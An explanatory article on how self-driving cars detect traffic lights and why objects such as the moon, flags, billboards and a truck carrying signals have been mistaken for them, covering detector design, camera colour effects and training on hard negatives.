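# Objects that look like traffic lights and how they mislead self-driving cars

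## How does a self-driving car find and read a traffic light?

A traffic-light look-alike, or distractor, is an object that looks like a traffic signal in a car's camera images but is not a signal that governs the car. Some look-alikes are there by chance, such as a low moon or a red shop sign, while others are pictures or lights that someone puts up in the hope that an automated car will respond to them. Both kinds matter because an automated car gets the colour of a signal almost entirely from camera images, and its software has to pick the signal out of everything else in the picture that glows red, yellow or green.

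The long-established design for driving software is a modular pipeline, with separate stages for perception (what surrounds the car), planning (what the car should do) and control (steering, throttle and brakes). An end-to-end model is instead a single trained network that turns camera images into a driving path or commands. It need not produce a separate output for a traffic light and its colour, so engineers may have no intermediate result to check or overrule.

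### Why a camera has to do the reading

A signal head, the housing that holds the lamps of one traffic light, is a solid object. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can record its outline, and radar may pick up an echo from it. Neither can tell which lamp is on, because switching on a lamp changes the light it emits but not its shape or position. Fairfield and Urmson (2011) wrote in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, an early paper from Google, that the state of a standard light "can only be perceived visually". Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, still describe cameras as the dominant sensor for traffic lights, with lidar and radar in supporting roles. Lidar can miss even the housing because its vertical field of view is limited, as Wu, Amenta and colleagues (2023) point out in *aUToLights*, a paper on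 the University of Toronto's student-built car.

Some intersections broadcast their signal state by radio, so a car can get the colour without relying on its camera. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) lists communication with roadside equipment among the usual supplements to camera detection. If the car receives no such message, nothing else on board can check the colour the camera detects.

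A self-driving car can read the signal state (red, yellow, green, an arrow, flashing or off) from the colour and position of the lit lamp. The common vertical signal head has red at the top and green at the bottom, so position still helps when glare washes out the colour. But layouts differ between regions, and Zhao and colleagues list that variation among the field's open problems.

### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

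The first stage is image capture, and the main difficulty is range. A car at 50 km/h covers 100 metres in about seven seconds, so the software needs a usable picture of the signal from roughly that far away. Wide lenses make distant lights look tiny. Burnett, Qian and colleagues (2020) report in *Zeus*, an account of an earlier Toronto car, that adding a camera with a 30-degree view to cameras with 80-degree views extended the range of visual detection from 50 to 100 metres. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the average traffic light in one widely used set of road images from Bosch is only 11 by 23 pixels, which leaves little detail to distinguish a lamp from any other coloured spot.

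A model called the detector then draws a box around each supposed traffic light and labels its state. Early detectors followed hand-written rules. Some kept only pixels within a set colour range (colour thresholds), some searched for round lamps or upright housings, and some compared patches of the image with a stored picture of a signal (template matching). Wu and colleagues list brake lights, stray reflections and pedestrian signals as typical false alarms of these methods. All three can pass a test for small, bright, red objects.

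Convolutional neural networks have largely replaced such rules for finding lights. Developers give a network thousands of images in which people have drawn boxes around the traffic lights, and training adjusts the network's weights until its boxes match theirs. The network can then use the housing, the pole and the surroundings as well as colour, without anyone specifying which. In an earlier review, Pavlitska and colleagues found that most designs adapt a general-purpose detector, usually one of the YOLO ("you only look once") family, which processes the whole image in a single pass.

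Colour thresholds are still used to read a light whose place in the image is already known. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of rare driving situations, gets its traffic-light labels this way. The procedure takes the pixels inside the outline of an annotated light, keeps the bright ones and checks their hue. It matched the human labels for 97.81 per cent of 11,318 lights. Yellow caused most of the errors, probably because its hue range overlaps with that of red. TIER IV's *traffic light classifier*, a module in the open-source driving system Autoware, comes in a colour-threshold version and a neural one. A threshold works well when it is given the right pixels, but it can't tell a tail light from a red traffic light.

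Once a self-driving car has detected a traffic light and identified its colour, it must still work out whether the light governs its own lane. This step is called relevance assignment. At a large intersection, one frame can contain several signals, some for other lanes and some for the next junction. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, argue that the planner needs to know separately whether the car may go straight on, turn left, turn right or make a U-turn. They trained a network to give those four answers from a single forward image. On one subset of their benchmark, it output "go" in 13.7 per cent of the cases where the signal required a stop, and "stop" in 4.2 per cent of the cases where the signal allowed the car to go. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, made the first and more dangerous error in 32.2 per cent of cases where the signal required a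 stop. The tests used isolated images, without a map or earlier frames, so these figures are not error rates for a complete car.

The common strategy for relevance, as *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) describes it, is to consult a detailed map. Such a map supplies a map prior, meaning stored positions of known traffic lights from which software can predict where in the image each signal should appear. Suppose a light lies x metres to the side of the camera's axis, y metres below it (negative for a light overhead) and z metres ahead. It then lands at the pixel

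u = f·x/z + c₁, v = f·y/z + c₂,

where f is the focal length in pixels and (c₁, c₂) is the centre of the image. The method is only as good as the car's knowledge of its own position and heading. At 100 metres, a heading error of one degree moves the predicted position by about 1.7 metres, more than five times the width of a typical signal head. Developers who do without a map fall back on rules such as "take the largest and topmost light", and these often fail at complex intersections.

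Tang, Shen and Chen (2021), in *Fooling Perception via Location*, showed in simulation that a relevance error can make a car run a red light even when the software reads colours correctly. They fed false GPS positions to Apollo, the open-source driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, in a scene where every traffic light was real. When the false position was three metres to the side of the true one, the software stopped examining the red light in front of the car and examined the green light at the next intersection instead. The car ran the red light in all five runs at that setting.

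Single frames are noisy, so most systems smooth the reading over time. The simplest filter takes the most frequent state over the last N frames, and Wu and colleagues point out its price: after a light changes, the old state persists for about N/2 frames. Their own car uses a hidden Markov model, a filter that combines each new reading with the probability that a real light would have changed in that way since the last frame:

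new belief ∝ reading × (transition probabilities × old belief).

In an invented example that ignores yellow, the filter starts at 98 per cent red, a red light has a 1 per cent chance of turning green between frames, and the detector wrongly gives green a probability of 80 per cent. The filter's belief in red falls to 89 per cent after one such frame, 65 per cent after two and 31 per cent after three, so it takes only three wrong frames in a row for green to become the more likely state. The Toronto system also ignores a new light until it has appeared in two consecutive frames, on the assumption that false detections are scattered and seldom recur in the same spot. This works for random detector noise, but a shop sign stays in the same place and can be detected in consecutive frames.

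Finally, the planner uses the light's state to decide how the car should move. On green, the car may proceed if the way is clear, and on red it must stop at the line. A missing reading is harder to handle. Tang and colleagues found that Apollo stops the car when the map contains a light but the detector reports none. Zou and colleagues, however, label a manoeuvre with no signal of its own as "go", since many right turns have none. A network trained on those labels may therefore output "go" when it overlooks a red light, and a later stage would have to catch the mistake.

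### Baidu Apollo as an example

The Toronto car runs its detector first and then matches the results to the map, whereas Apollo starts with the map. *Traffic Light Perception*, the documentation for Apollo 2.0, describes a module that repeatedly queries the map for lights ahead of the car. For each light, the map returns four corner points, which the software projects into the images from two cameras, one with a 25 mm telephoto lens and one with a 6 mm wide-angle lens. The software picks the camera with the longest lens that still has all the lights in view.

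Because the projected position is unreliable, the software draws a larger rectangle around it, called the region of interest, and a neural detector searches only there. If the detector finds more lights than the map predicts, the software chooses among them by detection score, position and shape. A second network, the colour classifier, then estimates the probability that each chosen box is red, yellow, green or black. The most probable colour becomes the light's state if its probability is high enough. Otherwise the output is black, which here means uncertain. If the detector finds nothing in the region, the state is "unknown" and the classifier doesn't run.

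A final step corrects the result using earlier readings. It leaves a clear red or green unchanged and replaces a black or unknown reading with the last state that had been stable for a while, if there is one. Apollo's assumed signal sequence never goes from red to yellow, so this step treats yellow directly after red as red until green appears. Version 5.0, which Tang and colleagues tested, kept the same core of map region, detector and colour classifier. Autoware also uses its map to select the part of the image to examine, according to TIER IV's *Detection*.

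Because of this order, a moon well outside the region of interest never reaches Apollo's detector, but a red lamp inside the region could be selected instead of the real signal.

### Three ways to be wrong

Errors in reading lights fall into three types. In a fabrication, or false positive, the system reports a traffic light that does not exist, as when the detector draws a box around the moon and labels it yellow. In a vanishing, or false negative, it misses a real light, for example when low sun washes out a red lamp. In a state flip, it finds a real light but misreads its state, for example red as green.

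Look-alikes mainly cause fabrications. Pavlitska and colleagues, who study deliberate attacks, set aside fabrication and vanishing as less realistic threats because a stored map can make up for a missing light and invented lights give implausible results. They concentrate on state flips, which they call mislabelling. Their reasoning is sound for a car that checks its detections against an accurate map, but weaker for a car without one. Accidental look-alikes also occur whether or not an attacker would find them worthwhile.

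What the car does depends on more than the type of error. A fabricated red light can stop a car on an open road, and a fabricated green one can have serious consequences if the software uses it instead of the real red light beside it. Tang's GPS experiment fits none of the three types because the failure was in relevance assignment.

### With and without a driver

The consequences of an error also depend on whether a person is supervising. Engineers grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, called driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and must take over whenever it goes wrong. At Level 4, called driverless operation, the system does all the driving within a limited area or set of conditions and cannot rely on a human to take over.

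Level 2 and Level 4 systems can differ a good deal in equipment, even under one brand. Apollo's *Perception* (2018), the documentation for version 2.5, describes a Level 2 system for motorways with one forward camera, one radar and no map. It did not support intersections, so it did not need to read traffic lights. In 2021, Tang and colleagues noted that makers of Level 2 systems, including Tesla, had begun to add traffic-light detection, which the paper regards as essential at Level 4. They also noted that Tesla's cars had no lidar and relied on GPS to locate themselves, while most Level 4 cars combined several sensors to do this.

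If a supervised car stops because it mistakes a shop sign for a red light, the driver can recognise the error and press the accelerator, but a driverless car remains stopped until its software changes its output or someone outside the car intervenes. Supervision protects less well against mistaking a red light for green, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in every second that the driver takes to notice.

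## Which real objects have been taken for traffic lights?

Most of the known cases come from videos that Tesla owners posted in 2020 and 2021. Tesla's touchscreen shows the objects that the software detects, including traffic lights, so an owner can film the false light and the real object in one shot. Other makers' cars may have made similar mistakes without displaying them, so the large share of Tesla cases is weak evidence that Tesla's software was worse.

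A Tesla that shows a false light on its screen would not necessarily brake for it. The feature that makes the car respond to signals, Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, arrived in April 2020. More than a year later, Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) reported that it was still in beta and that owners had to switch it on. With the feature on, a false light of any colour could slow the car. According to Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the Model 3 manual, the car slows for every light it detects, including green and switched-off ones, and stops unless the driver confirms that it should continue.

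Reporters at the time used the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) almost interchangeably. Autopilot was Tesla's standard driver assistance, and FSD was a paid extension. Both were Level 2 systems.

Objects mistaken for traffic lights fall into four groups, based on what they share with a signal: glowing discs, printed shapes, real signal heads in the wrong place, and working signals meant for other traffic.

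### The moon, the sun and lamps at night

In July 2021 a Tesla owner, Jordan Nelson, posted a video of a highway drive with a yellow moon ahead. Udayavani's *Tesla’s Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (2021) reports that the car's screen showed a yellow traffic light that seemed to come closer and pass the car, and then showed another. *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light*, entry 145 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the case to 23 July and includes Nelson's complaint that the car "wanted to keep slowing down".

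Accounts of the car's response differ. Robitzki, in *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Moon for Yellow Traffic Light*, reported that it held a steady 64 mph (103 km/h) and drove through each supposed yellow light. Input's *Tesla's Autopilot thinks the moon is a big old traffic light* said it slowed gently each time. In replies relayed by Automology's *Tesla’s Autopilot Thought the Moon was a Yellow Traffic Light*, Nelson wrote that the car had not slowed drastically but that he could feel it hesitate. These accounts could all be true if each hesitation was too brief to change the speed reading much. But every account relies on Nelson and his one clip, and none appears to draw on the car's speed record.

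The endless succession of lights probably has a geometric cause. A real signal 5 metres above the camera is about 3 degrees above the horizontal at 100 metres and 11 degrees at 25 metres, so it climbs in the image as the car approaches, while the moon stays at the same height. If the software treats a yellow disc 5 degrees up as a lamp at signal height, it will place the lamp about 57 metres ahead, which a car at 64 mph covers in two seconds. By then the lamp should be behind the car, but the disc is still in view, so the software registers it as a new light.

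Another owner replied to Nelson with a video of the same error, according to Business Insider, so a fault in one car's cameras is an unlikely explanation. Robitzki doubted that the error was an "edge case", the industry's term for an unusual situation that confuses the software, because the moon is so often in the sky. A yellow moon low over the road and straight ahead is less common, though. Nobody knows how many Teslas drove towards such a moon without showing a false light, so the video can't be used to calculate an error rate.

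Low sun has produced the same display. In *Tesla Autopilot/FSD Quirk*, a post on the owners' forum Tesla Motors Club, a driver reported that yellow traffic lights repeatedly appeared on the screen during a morning highway drive, when the sun was low and slightly orange from haze. The driver did not have FSD and was using only adaptive cruise control, and the car drove normally. Business Insider also mentions owners whose cars displayed the sun as a red light.

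The evidence for street lamps and tail lights comes from recorded images. *LightFormer* (Ming, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that takes ten successive camera images and outputs whether the car may go straight on and whether it may turn left, without drawing a box around any light. The night scenes came from the LISA dataset, road footage from a laboratory at the University of California. At night the dark housing of a signal disappears from the image, so the lamp's colour is the only clue, and street lamps add competing colours. The first version of the network was right about going straight on in only 45 per cent of the night samples.

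Ming and colleagues then let the network store twenty typical patterns for each answer instead of one, so that quite different scenes could all count as "go". Accuracy rose to 97 per cent. They also show two night scenes in which the network failed, one with many light sources and one with tail lights and street lamps ahead. In each scene, the network output "stop" for both directions although the car was free to go. They attribute these errors to the network using the wrong part of the image.

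Those two scenes show only one side of the risk. The published percentages fit a night test of 257 samples in which the improved network made eight errors, each time giving "go" when the right answer was "stop". The pictured failures must therefore come from other footage or another version of the network. Ming and colleagues attribute the night failures in general to tail lights, street lamps, headlights and lost detail, but they don't give a count for each, so the eight dangerous errors may or may not involve a look-alike. In two daytime failures, the network allowed a prohibited left turn because the signal was far away in very dim or very bright surroundings.

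### Flags, signs and billboards

Objects that don't emit light can be mistaken for traffic lights. In October 2020 the Reddit user cyntrex posted a video from inside a Model 3 stopped in front of two flags at a service station. Each flag had the word "coop" written vertically in bold, rounded red and orange letters. Interesting Engineering's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights* (2020) reported that the traffic lights on the car's screen switched between red and yellow as the flags waved. Schrader (2020), in *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light*, added that the false lights lit up when the letters were easier to read, and identified the software as standard Autopilot. Tesla had released a test version of a more capable FSD to selected customers that week, and some coverage confused the two systems. The AI Incident Database lists the case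 as entry 97, dated 22 October 2020, with the Interesting Engineering article as its only report.

The car was stationary, so the video cannot show whether the false lights would have made it brake. Schrader advised the driver to press the accelerator, which assumes that the lights were holding the car in place, but the published descriptions don't establish that. In Apollo, the flicker could become a steady red light if such a flag hung where the map predicted a signal, because Apollo's correction step treats yellow directly after red as red.

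The software detected a stop sign, not a traffic light, in the Burger King and billboard cases that often appear in lists of traffic-light mistakes. Business Insider reported that, soon after the feature's release in April 2020, an owner filmed his car starting to slow for a roadside Burger King sign on a 40 mph road and then carrying on. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020), a June 2020 entry in its AI incident monitor, reports that the car also stopped. Business Insider's account is more reliable because the entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. Tesla corrected the error in a later update, and Burger King offered a free burger to owners whose cars had stopped at its signs.

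In April 2021 an owner noticed that his car always came to a full stop at the same spot in the middle of a road. His video shows a billboard there with a picture of a stop sign. The repetition suggests that the error did not depend on a temporary combination of weather and light.

OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) describes a later, deliberate case in which Jason Carr, who makes online videos, got Waymo's driverless taxis to stop by wearing a shirt with a stop sign on it. These cases show that driving software can respond to a flat picture of road equipment, but it may not respond in the same way to a flat picture of a traffic light, which has to resemble a lit lamp as well as a housing.

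### Real traffic lights on a truck

In June 2021 a Tesla Model 3 driver filmed the car's screen showing traffic lights streaming towards the car as it travelled at more than 80 mph (129 km/h). A second video from the driver showed that the car was following a truck loaded with switched-off traffic lights, according to Futurism's *Watch Tesla Autopilot Get Bamboozled by a Truck Hauling Traffic Lights* (2021). The car never seemed to try to stop. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla FSD Misidentified Truck Hauling Traffic Lights as Trail of Traffic Lights* (entry 533) dates the case to 2 June 2021 and gives the system as FSD, whereas Futurism calls it Autopilot.

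The detector correctly identified the objects as traffic lights, but the system treated the truck's cargo as equipment fixed beside the road. The truck was moving in the same direction as the car, so the lights, like the moon, never fell behind, and the software apparently kept adding new lights to account for them.

It is unclear why the car kept its speed. According to Tesla's manual, the car slows even for traffic lights that are switched off, so detecting the lights should have been enough to slow it if the feature was on. Perhaps the driver had left the feature off, or perhaps the software used the GPS data mentioned in the manual to establish that the road had no junction there. The footage fits both explanations, but only the second would mean that a software safeguard worked.

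Unlit signals are also hard to classify. Burnett and colleagues trained their competition car's detector only on red and green lights, and its output for unlit signals was nearly random. They encountered this problem with flashing red lights, which are dark for part of each cycle, and concluded that the detector should be trained to recognize "off" as a separate state. A detector like theirs would have classified a truckload of unlit signals as a random mixture of red and green.

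Max Little, a mathematician quoted by Futurism, guessed that Tesla's training data had contained no such truck. He took the case as a sign that recording more data will probably never be enough for full autonomy. The Burger King correction shows that a developer can remove a particular confusion once someone reports it, but it doesn't address Little's main concern, which is the objects that nobody has reported yet.

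### Signals meant for someone else

A city junction can also contain signals for pedestrians, cyclists, trams and oncoming traffic. These are real, working signals, so a better test of colour or shape will not necessarily exclude them. The evidence on them comes from datasets and experiments rather than owners' videos.

The DriveU Traffic Light Dataset contains image sequences from 11 German cities. *Detecting Traffic Lights by Single Shot Detection* (2018) puts it at more than 230,000 hand-labelled lights in over 300 classes, with tags for colour, orientation, number of lamps, relevance to the car and the symbol on the lens. The paper treats signals for pedestrians and trams as negligible for a driving system, so a box that the detector draws around one normally counts as neither a false positive nor a success. In some other test images, however, a box around a pedestrian signal or a signal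 for oncoming traffic does count as a false positive. The same detector's published false-positive rate can therefore differ depending on the scoring rule.

*Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019) used the same dataset but removed the pedestrian and cyclist signals, keeping only lit signals that faced the car and had at least three lamps. This selection makes sense for finding the lights that matter, but it discards the labels of unlit signals and signals facing away from the car, which a detector will encounter on the road. Another weakness is that annotators assigned the relevance labels by looking at the images.

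Signals for other lanes and junctions are the hardest to tell from the car's own, because they are also meant for cars. Ming and colleagues consider deciding which signal applies to the car error-prone where two junctions are close together, and the simulated GPS attack on Apollo showed that such an error can make a car run a red light.

### How strong is the evidence?

A braking case from China is better documented than those in the Tesla videos, because the carmaker itself established what the software had detected and how the car had responded. The journalist Wu (2024) reported in *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China's Li Auto Says* that Li Auto investigated a rear-end collision involving one of its L9 Pro cars and confirmed that the driving system had braked for a picture of a truck on a roadside billboard. In this case, the look-alike resembled a vehicle rather than a traffic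 light.

The moon is the best supported of the traffic-light cases because two owners filmed it. The evidence for the flags and for the truck comes from one driver's footage each. Entry 533 in the AI Incident Database lists two reports, but both rely on the same driver's video. One is a tweet sharing it, and the other is Futurism's article about it. The evidence for the low sun is a driver's written account in a forum post. A clip of the car's screen is good evidence that the software detected a traffic light that wasn't there, but much weaker evidence about braking, because the driver's foot is usually out of view and a slight change of speed can have many causes.

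Tesla has also replaced all the software versions in these videos, and nobody seems to have repeated the drives with a current one. The cases show that each confusion was possible in 2020 or 2021, but it is unknown how a new car would respond to the same flag or moon.

More recent reports concern real signals. In 2025 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, cited 18 complaints and one media report about Teslas with FSD engaged at junctions. Some complaints alleged that the car had failed to detect or display the correct state of a traffic light. In May 2026 a Waymo taxi drove through a red light in Dallas that the company described as "heavily dimmed" when viewed from the right-turn lane, according to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*. No report from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe a free-standing object that a car displayed or obeyed as a traffic light. The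 software may have improved, or mistakes such as taking the moon for a traffic light may no longer be novel enough to report.

No public dataset appears to count false positives by the type of object mistaken for a traffic light. *VATLD* (2020), which presents a tool for inspecting traffic-light detectors, combines all false positives into one total, so a moon, a tail light and a shop sign would each add one to the same number. Engineers using the tool can open a visual summary of the false positives and could sort them by hand into lamps, signs and flags.

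## Why do similar colour and shape mislead a detector?

A detector works on patches of pixels, and two very different objects can produce almost the same patch. In a camera image, the moon and a yellow lamp may both appear as a yellowish disc about 17 pixels wide. This is partly because the camera loses detail and alters colours. Much of the rest comes from training, which does little to teach a detector the difference when the images include thousands of lamps and hardly any moons.

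### How small a signal is in the image

Four datasets that developers use to train and test detectors give an idea of how little of a signal reaches the software. Pavlitska and colleagues list the average size of the labelled boxes in each:

| Dataset | Average box (width × height, in pixels) | Pixels in a box of that size | Average number of lights per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSTLD (Bosch) | 11 × 23 | 253 | 1.85 |
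| LISA | 35 × 56 | 1,960 | 2.96 |
| HDTLR | 20 × 55 | 1,100 | 2.15 |
| DTLD (DriveU) | 16 × 51 | 816 | 7.02 |

In an average box from the Bosch images, three stacked lamps would have to fit in a height of 23 pixels, so each could be at most seven or eight pixels across. At that scale the visors over the lamps mostly vanish and an arrow shrinks to a few coloured pixels. A disc 5.5 pixels wide differs from a square of the same width by only about one and a half pixels in each corner, so a small lit window can look much like a round lamp.

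The number of pixels that a lamp covers depends on the camera and the distance:

width in pixels ≈ p × (180/π) × D/d,

where p is the number of pixels per degree of view, D is the lamp's diameter and d is its distance in the same unit. Take a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, which is an average of 32 pixels per degree. A 300 mm lamp 100 metres away spans 0.17 degrees and covers about 5.5 pixels. The moon spans about 0.52 degrees and covers about 17 pixels, as much as the same lamp at 33 metres. It is therefore well within the range of sizes that a detector has to accept.

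Changing the lens doesn't help, because it enlarges or shrinks the moon and the lamp equally. The dataset *DualCam* (2022) comes from two cameras that record images 1,920 pixels wide, one with a 48-degree field of view and the other with a 125-degree field. By the same arithmetic, the moon would be about 21 pixels wide in the narrow view and 8 in the wide one, and a lamp at 33 metres would be the same size as the moon in both.

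Over several seconds, the change in size distinguishes the lamp from the moon. The lamp grows from 5.5 to 17 pixels as the car covers 67 metres, while the moon stays the same size. But at 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, a lamp 33 metres away grows by only about a quarter of a pixel from one frame to the next, and a detector that processes each frame on its own can't use the growth.

Detectors seem to learn the typical size of a signal in training. Pavlitska and colleagues photographed a portable traffic light, of the type used at roadworks, from 2 to 10 metres away, and it could be detected reliably only from more than 6 metres. They attributed this to the light appearing larger in their images than lights do in the training datasets. Size can therefore lower a detector's score for a real signal that is close, but not for the moon, which appears about as large as a typical signal.

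Lack of detail more often makes a detector miss a real light than report a false one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a test in which errors were far more frequent at long range, and most were missed lights rather than confusions of red and green. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and software discards boxes below a chosen threshold. *VATLD*, for example, counts a box with no real light in it as a false positive only if its confidence is above 0.5. Developers can lower the threshold to recover some of the faint, distant lights, but this also produces more false positives from lamps and signs that resemble them.

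### What the camera does to colour

Software often describes colour by its hue, an angle on a colour wheel with red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60 and green at 120. A "yellow" signal is really amber, which lies between red and yellow, as do orange street lamps, turn indicators and a moon low in the sky. Hue alone doesn't identify the kind of object. *Color Segmentation on FPGA Using Minimum Distance Classifier*, a 2022 paper on road signs, reports that its colour-based method mistook yellow buildings for signs. It proposes a later check for numerals in the coloured region, since buildings normally have none. A plain round lamp has no numerals or other markings to check.

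The camera can also change the hue. Each pixel stores separate values for red, green and blue, and each value has a maximum, usually 255. When a lamp is too bright for the exposure, the strongest value reaches that maximum while the others keep rising. The table follows an invented red lamp through a simplified camera:

| Light reaching the sensor | Recorded red, green, blue | Hue | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
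| normal | 200, 40, 20 | 7° | red |
| 5 times as much | 255, 200, 100 | 39° | amber |
| 10 times as much | 255, 255, 200 | 60° | pale yellow |
| 20 times as much | 255, 255, 255 | none | white |

As exposure increases, a detector that relied on hue would classify the same red lamp as red, then yellow, then colourless. This is a particular problem at night, because the long exposure a camera needs to show the road is far too long for a lamp. The colour then survives mainly in the halo, a ring of light scattered by the lens or by moisture in the air, which is dim enough to stay below the sensor's maximum. To find signals at night, a detector has to accept white discs with coloured rims, and an overexposed street lamp or tail light can look identical.

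White balance also shifts colours. To make white surfaces look white under orange or bluish light, a camera multiplies the red, green and blue values by different factors. A pale yellow patch recorded as 200, 180, 120 has a hue of 45 degrees, close to amber. If the camera raises blue by half, the patch becomes 200, 180, 180, which is nearly grey. The same moon could therefore look like a yellow lamp under one setting and a pale disc under another, so the error may not recur when a driver repeats the drive.

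Many LED signals also flicker, switching on and off too fast for people to notice. Suppose a lamp pulses 100 times a second and is lit for half of each cycle, and a camera takes 30 frames a second with an exposure of one millisecond. Depending on the timing, the camera can record the lamp as lit in two frames and dark in the third, in a repeating pattern. The moon and a painted sign don't flicker, so in this respect they give the detector steadier input than a real LED signal does.

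Weather and movement degrade the image further. The survey *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) lists sun glare, darkness, motion blur, rain and snow among the main difficulties in detecting traffic lights and signs.

Small colour differences are hard to detect even for large general models. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, on detecting an item that differs from the others. When the colour difference was clear, Qwen2-VL-72B was right every time and GPT-4o more than 99 per cent of the time. When it was minimal, accuracy fell to 60.1 per cent for Qwen2-VL-72B and 66.1 per cent for GPT-4o. Both models are now old and the images were not road scenes, but the result may be relevant to traffic lights because amber and red are also close in colour.

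Yellow is also rare, since a signal shows it for only a few seconds in each cycle. *Fourier Domain Adaptation for Traffic Light Detection in Adverse Weather* (2024) notes that an earlier system classified yellow lights poorly, probably because it had fewer training examples of them. With few examples, a detector learns little about the limits of the yellow class. That may have contributed to Tesla's software labelling the moon as a yellow light, although the moon's colour is enough to explain the mistake.

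### What is left of the shape

A traffic light can be recognised by its shape as well as its colour. It has round lamps in a dark housing, usually three in a vertical stack with one lit. Each of these features rules out some look-alikes. For example, the moon has no housing, and tail lights come in pairs side by side. The survey *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) describes a 2014 system that combined a colour test with a search for dark boxes and ran only where a map predicted a signal.

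But darkness hides the housing and the unlit lamps, and distance blurs the gaps between the lamps. A look-alike may also have more than one of the cues, as the flags at the service station did. At a distance, their column of letters has the right colours, the right proportions and roughly the right number of round parts. The dark wall around a lit shop sign even looks something like a housing.

A detector can use shape better if it scores shape separately from colour. In a Waymo patent, *Classifier hierarchies for traffic light and traffic indicator detection*, Ferguson and Wendel (2017) describe one classifier for the colour of the lit part and another for its shape, each with its own confidence. The shape classifier can work on a greyscale copy of the image, so a vivid red cannot raise the shape score. A further classifier can measure brightness to separate objects that emit light from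 those that don't. This should help rule out flags and printed signs, but not tail lights or the moon, which is bright enough at night to look like a lamp.

The patent also allows the car to act when only one of the two confidences is high. For example, the car can respond with caution when confidence is high that a lamp is red but low for its shape. This helps when a branch half hides a real signal, because stopping for an uncertain red is usually safer than driving on. However, a red look-alike could also affect the car through its colour alone, provided that an earlier stage had already selected it as a possible signal. The patent describes a possible design, and Waymo's cars may work differently.

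### Why an unfamiliar object can get a high score

A model that labels the colour of a light has a fixed list of answers, such as red, yellow and green. It computes a raw score s for each answer and usually converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of yellow = exp(s_yellow) / (exp(s_red) + exp(s_yellow) + exp(s_green)).

The probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, whatever is in the picture. Suppose the raw scores are 1 for red, 4 for yellow and 0 for green. Yellow then gets 94 per cent. Now suppose the object resembles none of the three and every score is lower by six, at −5, −2 and −6. Yellow still gets 94 per cent, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The percentage therefore means only that yellow fits much better than red or green, and yellow may still fit poorly.

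Burnett and colleagues ran into this problem when they got near-random labels for unlit signals. An extra "off" or "unknown" class helps only if the model has learned during training what belongs in it.

Detectors can report that a box contains no traffic light. Many compute a separate score for whether an object is present, or treat the background as one more class. But these scores are also learned from the training images, and they are reliable only for the kinds of background those images contained. A toy detector with three features shows what can go wrong. It starts at −4, adds 3 for a bright disc, 3 for a signal colour and 2 for a dark housing, and converts the total t into a confidence of 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

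A signal in daylight has all three features, so its total is 4 and its confidence is 98 per cent. The moon lacks the housing, which lowers its total to 2, but that still gives a confidence of 88 per cent. A white lamp has only the disc and gets 27 per cent. Training could easily produce such weights, because nearly every bright disc of a signal colour in the training images was a signal, and many signals at night had no visible housing.

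A real network has the same weakness, although it has millions of weights and does more than add up named features. Training reinforces any combination of features that separates the lights from everything else in the training images. If two cues are enough to do that, the network may not learn to require the third.

### Training on the look-alikes themselves

Developers usually correct this by training on hard negatives, which are images without a traffic light that the detector wrongly scores as having one. They run a trained detector over a large collection of images, gather its most confident false positives, label them as background and train again.

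Ordinary training images contain plenty of background, but most of it is too easy to teach the detector much. A network that divides an image 640 pixels square into cells of 8 by 8 pixels has 6,400 cells, and the Bosch images contain fewer than two lights on average, so almost every cell is road, sky or building. The standard penalty for giving a background cell a confidence c is −ln(1 − c). This is 0.01 for a patch of road given a confidence of 1 per cent and 2.1 for the moon at 88 per cent, about 200 times as much. But one moon among 6,400 easy cells contributes only about 3 per cent of the image's total penalty, and most images contain no moon. Collecting hard negatives gives these rare mistakes a larger share of the penalty across the training set.

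The choice of negative examples also matters. In one example in Ferguson and Wendel's patent, the positive examples for a solid red light are images of red lights, and the negative examples are images of traffic lights in other states. Because these examples include no red signs, they teach a classifier to tell a red light from a green one but not from a red sign.

Training on hard negatives can make a detector miss real signals. Suppose that retraining on moons changes the toy detector so that it starts at −6 and adds 2 for a bright disc, 2 for a signal colour and 6 for a housing. The daylight signal still scores 98 per cent and the moon drops to 12, but a real signal at night also drops to 12 because its housing is invisible. The moon and the night signal give this detector the same input, so no choice of weights can separate them. The detector would need another feature, such as the pole,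 the road layout or movement between frames.

Developers therefore mix hard negatives with positive examples. *DASH* (2025) did this with a vision-language model that reports objects not in the picture. For each object, the training set contained 200 misleading images without it and 400 images with it, because a model trained only on the misleading images could learn to answer "no" every time. For validation, *DASH* held back one whole group of similar misleading images per object. This is a harder test than holding back random images, because the model has to reject a type of look-alike it was not trained on.

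*GHOST* (2025) tested such training on the model Qwen2.5-VL, using generated images that had made it report an absent object and others that did contain the object. Both sets had the same artificial style, so the model could not succeed by rejecting everything that looked artificial. After training, its score on POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in an image, rose from 88.7 to 93.2. Its score for answering general questions about images barely changed, from 89.5 to 89.4.

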